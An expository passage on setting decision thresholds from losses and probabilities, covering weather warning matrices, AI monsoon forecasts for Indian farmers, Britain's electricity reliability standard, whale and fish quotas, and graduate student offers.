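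The Met Office fixed the colour of each cell in its warning matrix in advance, and its forecasters decide which cell applies. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, by statisticians working with Met Office staff, describes how they did this in 2016. A "first-guess" tool counted the ensemble runs in each impact category, looked up the colour for each count and suggested the most severe. If a high likelihood of low-impact weather gave yellow and a low likelihood of high-impact weather gave amber, it suggested amber. Forecasters then used their judgement to set the final colour, considering the suggestion alongside other models, the vulnerability of the area and any warning already in force.

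The World Meteorological Organization has endorsed such matrices, and the weather services of Indonesia, South Africa and Barbados use them. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) points out that when a service describes impact only in words, two forecasters with identical probabilities can issue different warning colours, and nobody can easily check afterwards who was right. The Met Office reviews its warnings subjectively, and a recent attempt at a more objective check ran into difficulties.

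### A loss table for four warning levels

With four warning levels and four impact categories, the expected-loss rule needs a table of sixteen losses. Few people could supply sixteen figures, so the 2016 paper generates them from a formula with five adjustable settings:

$$L(a,x)=C(a)+R(a)\,D(x).$$

Here *C*(*a*) is the cost of the protection that people take at warning level *a*, *D*(*x*) grows with the severity of the weather *x*, and *R*(*a*) sets how much damage remains after that protection. The paper uses the formula for a typical user of warnings, such as a householder. It adds a separate table of invented "embarrassment scores" for the forecaster, whose reputation suffers after a wrong warning. In each cell below, the householder's loss comes first and the forecaster's second:

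| Warning | Very low impact | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 / 0 | 70 / 10 | 88 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Yellow | 4 / 20 | 38 / 0 | 46 / 10 | 52 / 70 |
| Amber | 12 / 50 | 28 / 10 | 31 / 0 | 34 / 10 |
| Red | 25 / 70 | 25 / 40 | 25 / 20 | 25 / 0 |

A needless red warning carries a loss of 25 for the householder and 70 for the forecaster, which affects their thresholds for each warning level. Suppose the weather will have either a very low impact or a high one. The householder's expected loss is smallest with a yellow warning once the chance of high impact passes 8%, with amber above 31% and with red above 59%. The forecaster's is smallest with green up to 36%, then amber, then red above 67%, and yellow is never best. At a 20% chance, the householder would want a yellow warning, but a forecaster guarding their own reputation would issue no warning.

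The researchers tried both tables on rainfall in Devon, in south-west England. They used 324 ECMWF ensemble forecasts from the winter of 2012–13 to learn how often each kind of forecast preceded heavy rain, then applied the expected-loss rule to 278 forecasts from the following winter. With the householder's losses, the rule gave a yellow warning when the most common range in the ensemble was 5–15 millimetres, amber at 15–20 and red above 20. With the forecaster's losses, it gave yellow at 15–18 millimetres, amber above that, and never red.

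The Met Office's first-guess rule produced warnings much like the forecaster's, with only one red warning in the second winter. The researchers suggest that the rule may not suit risk-averse users. However, the comparison uses the rule's suggested warnings, not those Met Office staff issued, and the householder's losses are hypothetical. The result is therefore better evidence of how much the loss table matters than of the Met Office warning too little.

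Another reason the forecaster's table leads to no red warnings is the short record. In the first winter, the ensemble's most common range was above 25 millimetres only five times, and more than 30 millimetres fell all five times. The statistical method adds one imaginary case to every cell of its records so that no outcome has an estimated chance of zero. For forecasts of 25–30 millimetres, which occurred four times, this lowers the estimated chance of more than 30 millimetres from 100% to about 62%, which is too low to justify a red warning.

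Warnings based on the corrected probabilities had the smallest total loss over the second winter, followed by those based on raw ensemble counts and then those based on long-run frequencies. Correcting the raw counts helped the householder much more than the forecaster.

### Rules that match no loss function

The 2016 paper calls a warning system "heuristic" if its rule was not openly derived from a forecast and a set of losses. All the systems it reviews, for severe weather, floods, hurricanes, Pacific tsunamis and volcanoes, are heuristic by this definition. Their operators often set thresholds from experience, such as the amount of rain that caused damage in a place in the past. Without a published loss function, forecasters may also let their own losses influence their warnings, perhaps without noticing, and users have no way to tell.

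A single yes-or-no threshold always implies a loss ratio, but a rule with several levels may not. According to the paper, the Met Office's rule implies none. Suppose, for example, that a service issues amber if the chance of medium impact is at least 40% or the chance of high impact is at least 20%, and yellow otherwise. It would issue amber for a forecast of 40% medium and 0% high, and for one of 0% medium and 20% high, but yellow for the forecast halfway between them, 20% medium and 10% high.

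No loss table can justify all three choices. Expected loss is a sum of losses weighted by their probabilities, so each warning's expected loss at the halfway forecast is the average of its expected losses at the other two. If amber has a lower expected loss than yellow at both of those, it must also have a lower expected loss at the halfway forecast.

### Thresholds that can be scored

Taggart and Wilke, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, keep the matrix but define it more precisely. They object that the Met Office's matrix has yellow cells in its lowest likelihood band, which includes probabilities close to zero. Taken literally, the matrix would keep the UK under a permanent yellow warning. In practice, forecasters wait for some minimum chance of severe weather before issuing one.

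They also make the severity categories overlap, so that "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme events. If the categories were separate, a service that issues a yellow warning when any category reaches a 10% chance would issue one for an 11% chance of moderate weather with no chance of anything worse. It would issue none if moderate, severe and extreme weather each had a 9% chance, although the chance of at least moderate weather would be 27%.

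One example is a flood service for a fictitious river town. At 3 metres the river covers a causeway and causes detours, at 4 metres it closes the primary school, and at 6 metres it cuts off a third of the town. For each level, the service asks residents how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm, and uses the answer to set the probability threshold. Residents consider the two equally bad at 3 metres, so the service issues a yellow warning at a 50% chance of passing that level. At 4 metres they consider a miss three times as bad, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, for an orange warning. At 6 metres they consider it four times as bad, which gives 20% for a red warning. The service issues the highest warning whose threshold the forecast reaches.

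The same ratios provide a way to score the forecaster. A false alarm scores the threshold and a miss scores one minus the threshold, so at 6 metres they score 0.2 and 0.8. The service then multiplies the scores by weights for the importance of each level, which the residents put at 1, 3 and 10. Lower totals are better:

| River passes | Threshold | Weight | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
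| 3 metres (yellow) | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 metres (orange) | 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 6 metres (red) | 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose a forecaster puts the chances of the river passing the three levels at 60%, 30% and 10%, and issues an orange warning. If the river peaks at 3.5 metres, the score is 0.75 for the false alarm at 4 metres. If it peaks at 6.5 metres, the score is 8 for the missed red. Issuing a red warning to be safe would add an expected 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the score, compared with 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 for staying at orange. Taggart and Wilke prove that forecasters always get the best expected score by reporting the bands that match their real probabilities.

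The scores amount to a loss function, although no resident had to put a price on any outcome. A 6.5-metre flood with no warning scores 0.5 + 2.25 + 8 = 10.75, while a red warning for a river that stays below 3 metres scores 3.25. The town therefore treats the worst miss as about 3.3 times as bad as the worst false alarm. Residents who think that ratio is too low for a flood that strands a third of the town could ask for a lower red threshold.

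Scoring the three levels separately has a drawback, because the town receives only one colour. Suppose a dam upstream might fail, and the chances of the river passing 3, 4 and 6 metres are 30%, 22% and 21%. The service issues a red warning because only the red threshold is reached. If red also sets off the detours and the school closure, the expected loss is 0.10 lower at 6 metres than with no warning, but 0.20 higher at 3 metres and 0.09 higher at 4 metres, so issuing no warning would be slightly better under the town's own figures. Such forecasts are probably rare, since a river that might pass 6 metres usually has a much higher chance of passing 3.

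The framework also allows a different matrix for each lead time, so the same probabilities can produce a higher warning colour as the flood gets closer. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a user who can wait for a better forecast should require a higher probability before acting.

### When false alarms reduce compliance

The thresholds so far assume that everyone acts on a warning. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, asked what a service should do if people stop responding after too many false alarms. They estimated that the villagers in Aesop's fable would lose $60 of working time by running to the hill and $600 of sheep by staying at home when there was a wolf, so the boy should have called whenever the chance of a wolf was above 10%. Up to 90% of his calls could then have been false alarms, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three.

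Let *q* be the compliance rate, the share of people who protect themselves after a warning. With a warning, the average loss per person is

$$qC+(1-q)\,pL,$$

and without one it is *pL*. The warning helps whenever *p* is above *C*/*L*, whatever the value of *q*. A service whose users ignore half of its warnings should therefore keep the usual threshold, as long as the share stays at half.

The answer changes if compliance depends on the threshold. Roulston and Smith assume, as the simplest case, that *q* equals the threshold *w*. Everybody obeys a service that warns only when it is certain, and nobody obeys one that warns every day. They also assume that every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. With *c* for the cost-loss ratio, the average loss as a fraction of *L* is

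$$J(w)=\tfrac12+c\,w(1-w)-\tfrac12\,w(1-w^2).$$

The first term is the average loss with no warnings, the second is the cost of protection, and the third is the damage that protection prevents. The loss is smallest at

$$w^*=\frac{2c+\sqrt{4c^2-6c+3}}{3}.$$

When protection costs almost nothing, this is 1/√3, or about 58%, where the standard rule gives a threshold close to zero. With a cost of 10 and a loss of 100, the best threshold is 59%:

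| Threshold | Share of warnings that are false alarms | Compliance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 46.0 |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 38.5 |
| 59% | 21% | 59% | 33.2 |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | 37.2 |

Never warning would give an average loss of 50, and full compliance at the 10% threshold would give 9.5. Raising the threshold to 59% therefore recovers only part of the loss caused by people not following warnings.

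At the time, the Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith thought this too high for such damaging events, unless imperfect compliance justified it. They tested whether it did with a more realistic model, in which high probabilities are rare and *q* = *w*^λ, where a larger λ means less tolerance of false alarms. For rare events, 60% is the best threshold only if λ is above about 3, which means that at most 22% of people would respond to a warning issued at that threshold. Even then, using 60% instead of *C*/*L* reduces the average loss by less than 5%, because people wait for near-certainty, which the forecasts almost never reach.

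The adjustment helps most when users are only slightly intolerant. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, λ of 0.2 and frequent high-probability forecasts, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it cuts the average loss by more than half. At that threshold 79% of people comply, compared with 40% at a threshold of 1%.

These results depend on how compliance changes with the warning threshold. Roulston and Smith made up a curve for this relationship, which they describe as poorly understood. People may copy their neighbours or react only to recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time. In LeClerc's experiment, reducing false alarms hardly improved students' decisions, which gives little support for a large effect of false alarms.

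Some users would want a lower threshold than the standard rule gives. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a user who cares about the total loss over a month of daily forecasts and wants to avoid a very bad month. The event occurs on average one day in 30, and the cost-loss ratio is 10%. To minimize expected loss, the user should accept false alarms on 8% of uneventful days, but to minimize value at risk, the user should accept them on 23%.

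With a loss of 100 per unprotected event, the cautious user protects on about seven days a month instead of three, and the average monthly loss rises from 81 to 99, compared with 100 for never protecting. This user gives up nearly all of the forecast's average saving to make a month with several unprotected events less likely. A service that raised its threshold to keep impatient users would serve this user worse.

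### Publishing the probability

Roulston and Smith conclude that a forecaster who issues plain warnings is making hidden assumptions about users' cost-loss ratios and tolerance of false alarms. They argue that forecasters unwilling to state and defend those assumptions should issue only probabilities and leave the decisions to users.

*On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* suggests a middle course in which users would enter their own losses on a website once, and the service would text each user the warnings that minimize that person's expected loss. People who can't fill in a loss table would still need a standard one. Neither approach works for a decision that binds everyone, such as closing a school.

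Farming suits the approach better, because each farmer decides when to plant their own land. In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent text messages with probabilistic forecasts of the local start of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, by the team that produced the forecasts, explains the reasoning behind the messages. Farmers who plant after the first rains can lose their crop if a long dry spell follows, and the harm depends on things the forecaster can't see, such as irrigation, the type of seed and whether anyone in the household has another job.

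As with the two towns and the wind warning, the same advice doesn't suit everyone. Suppose planting early gains a farmer 20 if the rains continue and loses 60 if there is a dry spell, while a neighbour with irrigation would gain the same but lose only 20. At a 30% chance of a dry spell, the farmer should wait and the neighbour should plant.

The argument holds only if the probabilities are calibrated and farmers understand them. The forecast must also include what farmers already know, because some will rely on it alone and could otherwise end up worse off. For example, farmers know by late June whether the rains have come. For an area around 18°N, the historical record alone gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June, but the chance is 42% if it has not started by 26 June.

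The team therefore required any forecast to beat the updated record. Beyond one week ahead, the AI weather models did not beat it on their own. A blend of the updated record with two AI models, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS, did better than the record alone up to four weeks ahead, and the ministry sent this blended forecast.

The model also assumes that one farmer's choice does not affect another's payoff. This may be wrong with 38 million recipients, because a forecast that persuades many farmers to switch to the same crop could lower its price. The theorem also compares users who make the best use of each message, but people do not always do so. LeClerc's students were given the probability and both costs, and still left the roads untreated on most days when the probability was just above the threshold.

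Farmers' preferences are mixed. After a smaller programme in 2024, Precision Development (PxD), the non-profit that led the design of the messages, reported in *Scaling Insights* that farmers wanted precise dates, honesty about past accuracy and short, simple messages. Probabilities help farmers judge how far to trust a forecast, but a list of chances for the coming weeks doesn't give a precise date and is not especially simple.

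### What India has measured

The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early, on 24 May, and then stalled from 29 May for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause, and their Brier score was about 20% better than that of forecasts based on the historical record. But the forecast map had only 28 large squares, and the team's evaluation left out the seven where the local rains had started before the first message went out.

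Measuring the benefit to farmers is harder, for reasons the team's own theory explains. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood and no flood comes, a trial comparing farmers with and without the forecast will record only the cost of the precautions. A cautious farmer may also use a forecast to choose drought-tolerant seed with a lower average yield, and be better off even though their expected income is smaller. The team therefore recommends counting the farmers who change a decision. If the forecasts meet the conditions above, the number of farmers who benefit on average is at least as large as that count.

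The first such count came from phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. According to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, a minister told parliament that 31–52% of farmers had adjusted their planting decisions, mostly by changing how they prepared the land or when they sowed. The surveys covered farmers in areas that had received the messages, according to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. They had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the forecast from changes farmers would have made anyway when the rains stalled. A farmer who misread a probability and planted at the wrong time would also count as having changed a decision.

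The state government of Odisha chose 57 administrative blocks at random to receive voice calls with the monsoon onset forecast. Harigaya (2025), in *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, registered a plan to compare farmers' planting dates, crop choices and understanding of probability in these blocks with those in about 60 others. Farmers in all the blocks received the forecast by text message, so the study can show whether a voice call adds anything to a text, but not whether a forecast is better than none or whether probabilities are better than a single date. The registration, from October 2025, lists the study as ongoing and gives no results.

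The estimates of money gained come from other sources. The economist Michael Kremer, who helped to lead the programme, said it was likely to generate more than $100 for farmers for each dollar the government spent (University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*). The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) puts the cost of sending the forecasts at less than half a cent per farmer and cites benefits of up to $141 per farmer from randomised trials of forecasts. At that price, even a tiny average gain would cover the cost of the messages, but that would not show that the gain came from giving probabilities.

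India has since expanded the approach. In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-based model. Every Wednesday, the model gives probabilities for the monsoon's progress up to four weeks ahead. It covers 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). The agriculture ministry is to pass the forecasts on to farmers.

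## Recorded decisions: electricity supply, whale quotas and student offers

Public bodies often have to record their reasons, and some of these records show how people used a forecast to make a decision and whether they compared the losses. British officials priced both sides of a decision about electricity supply and calculated a limit from the two prices. The International Whaling Commission adopted a limit because its members could not agree on prices, and a university department decided how many students to admit without stating its losses.

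### The price of a power cut

Britain is most likely to run short of electricity on a cold, still winter evening when several power stations have broken down. More capacity makes a shortage less likely, but customers pay for it every year, whether or not they need it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) buys capacity through Capacity Market auctions, in which generators, battery operators and other providers compete for payments to be available one or four years later.

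When ministers decide how much electricity capacity to buy, they have to consider a reliability standard. *The Electricity Capacity Regulations 2014* (2014) sets it at three hours of expected "loss of load" a year, averaged over the long term. Officials calculated the three hours from expected losses, using the method in the UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013), although the standard looks like an acceptable-risk rule.

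Suppose the country is considering one more megawatt of capacity, which would cost *C* a year. In each hour of shortage it would supply one more megawatt-hour, worth *V* to customers who would otherwise lose their power. The rest of the time it would make no difference. If the country expects *H* hours of shortage a year, the extra megawatt saves *HV*, so it is worth buying as long as *HV* is more than *C*. The country should stop adding capacity when

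$$H=\frac{C}{V}.$$

Officials estimated that new capacity would cost £47.18 per kilowatt a year, or £47,180 per megawatt, and that customers lost £16,950 for each megawatt-hour they went without. Dividing the cost by the loss gives 2.78 hours, which the government rounded to three.

This is the cost-loss ratio expressed in hours instead of as a probability. A year has 8,760 hours, so 2.78 hours of shortage a year means a 0.03% chance of shortage in any given hour. The town used the same reasoning to order road salt.

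The cost of capacity was the easier figure to estimate. Officials based it on the cheapest new power station, a simple gas turbine, and assumed that it would run for 25 years, return 7.5% a year to investors and earn nothing from selling electricity.

A wind farm can get its penalties from market prices, but power cuts have no market price, so the consultancy London Economics asked households and small and medium-sized firms how much money they would accept to put up with a power cut and how much they would pay to avoid one. People asked for more than they would pay, as they often do in such surveys. The government used the higher figures, reasoning that people already have a reliable supply and would be giving something up. It left out large industrial users, assuming that they could cut their own demand when prices rose or sell that flexibility in the auctions.

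The officials also calculated the standard for low and high values of each price:

| Value of lost supply, per megawatt-hour | Capacity at £31.89 per kilowatt | Capacity at £47.18 | Capacity at £66.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,290 (households only) | 3.10 hours | 4.59 hours | 6.43 hours |
| £16,950 (weighted average) | 1.88 hours | 2.78 hours | 3.91 hours |
| £35,490 (small firms only) | 0.90 hours | 1.33 hours | 1.87 hours |

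The answers range from about one hour of shortage a year to more than six, mostly because the value of lost supply varies. At the central cost of capacity, the calculation gives 1.3 hours for small firms and 4.6 for households. A grid can't easily be more reliable for a shop than for the flat above it, so the government had to use one average for both.

Some respondents to the government's consultation noticed another inconsistency. Ofgem, the energy regulator, had proposed pricing power cuts at only £6,000 per megawatt-hour when it charged companies that failed to deliver the electricity they had sold. With that price, the formula would give 7.9 hours. Officials replied that Ofgem's price had a different purpose and did not have to reflect the full loss to customers, because investors would be paid through the auctions to build capacity.

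### What counts as an hour of shortage

Under the regulations, an hour can count as loss of load even if nobody loses power. It counts if the grid operator orders a voltage reduction, tells generators to run at maximum output in an emergency, or brings in emergency electricity from abroad to avoid disconnecting customers. But the £16,950 is the value of avoiding an actual disconnection. The independent panel that reviews the government's capacity plans describes this mismatch in DESNZ's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026).

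The mismatch makes the standard stricter than its own prices justify. If customers lost power in only half of the counted hours, an extra megawatt would save £16,950 an hour in that half alone, and the formula would allow 5.6 counted hours a year instead of 2.8.

It also complicates comparisons between countries. In 2013 the government chose to measure shortages in hours partly because its neighbours did. France aimed for 3 hours a year, the Netherlands for 4 and Ireland for 8. The usual European definition counts only hours when customers lose power, so a country that allows three such hours a year would have many more hours of shortage by the British definition.

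### Buying more than the standard requires

In practice, ministers have bought enough capacity to keep the expected shortage well below three hours a year. In 2024 the grid operator recommended buying 6.8 gigawatts in the auction for the following year. The Panel of Technical Experts (2024) worried that critics might see this target as increasingly risk-averse, because it corresponded to an expected shortage of only about 0.1 hours a year. The *Winter Outlook 2025–26* (2025) from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which now runs the grid, put the expected shortage for that winter below 0.1 hours. For the winter of 2026–27, NESO's *Winter Watch* (2026) forecasts spare capacity of 5.9 gigawatts, about 9.5% of peak demand, after testing 30,000 possible winters.

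If a new megawatt costs £47,180 a year and is needed for only 0.1 hours, it is worth buying only if lost supply costs at least £471,800 per megawatt-hour, which is 28 times the survey figure. That multiple overstates ministers' caution, because existing plants may offer capacity for much less than a new one would cost, and companies also build batteries and wind farms for other reasons. Still, the panel concludes that since 2014 both the grid operator and ministers have consistently preferred more security than the standard requires.

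Part of the difference comes from NESO's use of "least-worst regret" to choose the amount it recommends. This method compares amounts across a set of possible winters without giving the winters probabilities. The regret of a choice in a given winter is how much more it costs than the best choice for that winter. NESO prices a shortage at the value of lost supply and excess capacity at the cost of new plants, then picks the amount whose largest regret is smallest.

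Suppose the choice is between 40, 41 and 42 gigawatts, and each gigawatt above 40 costs £50 million. In a normal winter, 40 is enough. In a tight winter, power cuts cost £200 million with 40 gigawatts, £60 million with 41 and nothing with 42. These figures are invented:

| Capacity bought | Cost in a normal winter (£ million) | Cost in a tight winter (£ million) | Largest regret (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
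| 40 GW | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 41 GW | 50 | 110 | 50 |
| 42 GW | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Least-worst regret selects 41 gigawatts. If the chance of a tight winter is 10%, the expected costs of the three options are £20 million, £56 million and £100 million, so the expected-loss rule selects 40. Buying 41 has the smallest expected cost only if that chance is between 36% and 83%. NESO can therefore use both official prices and still buy more than the expected-loss rule would, because its method ignores how likely each winter is.

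NESO is gradually replacing its separate scenarios with probabilities. Using least-worst regret with fewer scenarios led to lower capacity recommendations, so in 2025 and 2026 NESO added a "risk premium" to keep security at its earlier level. For the winter of 2027–28 the premium is 0.4 gigawatts, which would cost about £19 million a year at the price of new plants. If Britain expected three hours of shortage, this would prevent up to 1,200 megawatt-hours of lost supply, worth about £20 million, which would just cover the cost. At 0.1 hours it would prevent at most 40 megawatt-hours, worth less than £700,000.

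The panel notes that a blackout would damage NESO's reputation, but NESO pays nothing towards unnecessary capacity. Its incentives resemble those of the weather forecaster with the table of embarrassment scores, except that they would push NESO towards too much protection instead of too little. The panel says it has no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited this position. Ministers, who make the final decision, have broadly accepted NESO's level of caution, and three reviews of the Capacity Market have described the results as cost-effective.

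### The standard in 2026

The reliability standard is still three hours. In *Security of Electricity Supply*, a letter to NESO dated 14 July, the energy minister, Shanks (2026), set targets of 5.0 gigawatts for 2027–28 and 41.4 gigawatts for 2030–31. NESO had recommended these amounts, and Shanks wrote that he had taken the standard into account. The law firm CMS confirmed in *Capacity Market reset* that the government had kept the three hours. None of the auction changes proposed in DESNZ's *Capacity Market* (2026), a consultation that opened in September, would alter the standard.

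The panel asked the government in 2025 to reconsider the standard and its two prices, which are more than ten years old, and repeated the request in 2026. It wants ministers to decide formally how much risk they are willing to accept. Under its terms of reference, the panel can't say what the standard should be.

New prices might not change the three-hour standard much. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* uses a new customer survey to put the value of lost load at £23,271 per megawatt-hour, compared with £23,575 for the old estimate in 2025 prices. With the new value, three hours is the right standard if new capacity costs about £70 per kilowatt a year. The 2027 auctions will pay at most £75, which would give 3.2 hours.

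NERA warns that the value varies widely around the stable average, depending on the type of customer, how long the power cut lasts, when it happens and whether there is any warning. People care more about avoiding a power cut in winter than in summer, but they also use more electricity then, so the value per megawatt-hour is lower in winter. A planner who looked only at that figure would conclude that summer power cuts were worse.

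Another concern is that the standard counts only the hours of shortage. *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition*, a study for the government by LCP Delta and Frontier Economics, says that three hours may not reflect the risks of a grid that depends on the weather. Past shortages came mostly from separate breakdowns at peak demand, but future ones may come from long spells with little wind across a whole region, which could leave the country short of much more electricity for much longer. Two grids that both expect three hours of shortage a year could therefore have very different losses.

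The formula takes some account of this. If every lost megawatt-hour costs the same, an extra megawatt of capacity saves one megawatt-hour in each hour of shortage, whether the country is short by a hundred megawatts or ten thousand. The size of the shortage then affects the total loss but not the best amount of capacity. The formula fails if a megawatt-hour lost on the second day of a blackout does more harm than one lost in the first ten minutes, which seems likely for homes without heating. Frontier Economics' *The case for changing the GB Electricity Reliability Standard* cites Belgium, which buys additional capacity to limit rare, extreme events. It found some support for adding a similar measure in Britain, but no established method for setting the level. To calculate one, officials would need to know how the loss grows with the length and depth of a power cut, not just the average loss.

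### One day in ten years

North American planners have a similar limit without the prices. According to *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* (2011), utilities have for decades aimed to have an expected one day in ten years when they must cut off customers, and have historically planned strictly by counting such events. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity sales between US states, made the rule binding on planners in one region when it approved the *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011). Those planners must check every year whether their capacity meets the criterion.

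Users of the one-day-in-ten-years rule disagree about what it means. NERC (2021), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains that American studies usually count the days on which a shortage occurs, whereas European studies count hours. WECC's *ODITY Threshold Interpretations* (2022), from the body that oversees reliability in the western United States and Canada, reports that many utilities convert one day into 24 hours and allow themselves 2.4 hours of risk a year. But under the original count, a three-hour shortage counts as a whole day. If shortages typically last three hours, the rule allows only 0.3 hours a year.

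The two readings imply very different values for electricity. At the British cost of capacity, 2.4 hours a year is the best standard if customers lose about £19,700 for each megawatt-hour not supplied, which is close to the British survey figure. For 0.3 hours to be the best standard, they would have to lose about £157,000 per megawatt-hour. For this reason, *Resource Adequacy*, from the electricity research institute EPRI, warns against converting a standard from one measure to another.

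Planners have to rely on the forecast model to judge whether a grid meets such a limit, because ten years without a shortage are only weak evidence that it does. If shortages occur independently, a grid that averages exactly one day of shortage per decade has a 37% chance of going ten years without any, and a grid with twice the risk has a 14% chance.

The lack of a price doesn't make the North American rule wrong. Some customers might value their supply at £157,000 per megawatt-hour, and a utility could ask them whether they do. *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (2024), by a task force of the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), calls adequacy an economic trade-off and sets out options for including economics in the American criteria. It also discusses problems with the two prices that the British government used.

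### The bowhead whale quota

The Inuit peoples of Alaska and Siberia have hunted bowhead whales for centuries, for food and as a central part of their culture. Commercial whalers had severely depleted the western Arctic stock by the early twentieth century. When the International Whaling Commission began to regulate the Inuit hunt, its aims conflicted, because the whales needed to recover but the Inuit had not caused the decline. It allowed a limited hunt.

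The quota depended on the replacement yield, which is the largest number of whales that hunters can take in a year without reducing the population. Scientists estimated it with a model that adds births and subtracts natural deaths and kills. They did not know the birth and death rates exactly, so they ran the model with several combinations of low, central and high values and treated the spread of the results as a rough range for the true yield. The commission used the bottom of the range as a cautious limit.

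In 1991 the commission's Scientific Committee rejected this method as statistically invalid, as Raftery describes. Nobody could say how likely the true yield was to fall below the range, so a quota could be riskier than it looked. If three birth and death rates each have an independent 10% chance of being at or below their "low" value, all three are that low only once in 1,000 times, but at least one is 27% of the time. A range based on one low value at a time therefore has a very different level of risk from a range based on all three together, and neither comes with a probability attached.

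The committee asked for a method based on probabilities. Raftery and his colleagues developed one that combined the uncertainty about all the rates into a single probability distribution for the replacement yield. The committee recommended the 5th percentile of this distribution as the upper bound on the quota. The commission, made up mostly of politicians and civil servants from about 40 countries, accepted the bound and set the quota slightly below it to allow the stock to recover.

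The politicians then had only one number to discuss, the 5th percentile. Raftery reports that it got most of the attention and that hardly anyone considered the rest of the distribution, including its middle. The scientists still had to calculate the whole distribution to find the 5th percentile.

The Scientific Committee has considered formal decision theory for such problems but has generally not used it. To calculate an expected loss, it would have needed to say how the harm to the stock from killing a whale compares with the benefit to the Inuit community, and it did not think its members could agree on this. They did eventually agree that the risk of the stock declining because of the quota should be at most 5%.

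### Nineteen whales for one

A quota above the true replacement yield shrinks the stock by the difference, and a quota below it makes the hunters give up whales that the stock could have spared. The members could not discuss the ratio between these two losses, but it can be worked out from the limit. If both losses grow in proportion to the number of whales, the 5th percentile is the best quota when each whale taken above the yield is 19 times as bad as each whale given up.

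The record doesn't show anyone proposing an exchange rate between whales and Inuit welfare to the commission. Hunters' representatives could have objected to the figure of 19 because that many whales would feed many families, while killing one too many in a single year would hardly matter to a stock that the commission reviewed regularly. Delegates who opposed whaling could have replied that 19 was far too low for a species that commercial hunting had nearly wiped out. The commission had debated whaling bitterly for years, and publishing such a rate would probably have restarted the argument.

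The 5% limit may have been easier to agree on partly because large disagreements about the ratio lead to fairly small disagreements about the quota. Suppose, using invented figures, that the forecast yield is normally distributed with an average of 150 whales and a 5th percentile of 100. A delegate who considers catching one whale too many 9 times as bad as giving one up would want the 10th percentile, or 111 whales. One who puts the ratio at 39 would want the 2.5th percentile, or 90. Their ratios differ by a factor of more than four, but their quotas differ by only 21 whales, and the 5% limit of 100 is a reasonable compromise.

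The 19 to 1 ratio also assumes that catching each excess whale does the same harm. If the stock were close to collapse, catching the tenth would probably do more harm than catching the first.

Raftery calls the method successful because the stock grew substantially over the next ten years and the hunt continued. The growth shows that the quota was not dangerously loose, but not whether it was too strict. A quota at the 20th percentile might also have let the stock grow while giving the hunters more whales, but with only one stock and one quota, nobody can compare the two.

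The commission changed its method in the early 2000s and now sets limits for the bowhead hunt with a fixed formula called a Strike Limit Algorithm, which uses estimates of the population and of the communities' needs to calculate how many whales hunters may strike. Scientists chose it by testing competing formulas on many simulated whale populations, including some that fared worse than expected. They compared how well the population recovered and how fully each formula met the hunters' needs, but they kept the two results separate instead of adding them into one loss, and the commission still has no agreed value for a whale.

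### The 5% rule for fish stocks

Fisheries scientists use the same percentage to limit the risk of depleting a fish stock. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic, considers a long-term plan for a stock precautionary only if the chance of the stock becoming depleted is at most 5% in any year. A stock is depleted when the mass of fish old enough to breed is below a critical level, at which the stock may produce too few young to replace itself.

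The whale ratio of 19 to 1 doesn't apply to the fishing rule, which limits the chance of crossing a line rather than the size of an error. The loss that the fishing rule implies for depletion depends on the trade-off for each stock. Suppose a fleet could catch another 1,000 tonnes a year if the allowed chance of depletion rose from 5% to 6%. Refusing the extra catch has the smaller expected loss only if a year of depletion is worse than losing 1,000/0.01 = 100,000 tonnes of catch. For another stock, the same 1,000 tonnes might raise the chance by only 0.1 percentage points. Refusing it would then imply that a year of depletion is worse than losing a million tonnes.

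A fixed percentage therefore implies very different losses for the same outcome, as the evacuation limit did for the flood plain and the chemical works. Some of the difference may be justified, since one stock may support more predators or recover more slowly than another, but the 5% limit applies whether or not it is. The limit does give governments that share a stock and disagree about its value a rule they can all check.

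### Twenty-three student offers

The statistics department at the University of Washington, where Raftery works, makes funding offers to new graduate students every December for the following September. It can't withdraw an offer, and it doesn't know how many students will accept, how many current students will leave or how much research money its staff will win.

Until 2009 the department worked with the expected number of each. It usually ended up with too few students and had to give about four teaching assistantships a year to students from other departments, in a programme that took in about ten new students. This left statistics courses with less qualified teaching assistants. If too many students accepted, the department would have to find money for them elsewhere in the university, which was difficult and stressful but possible.

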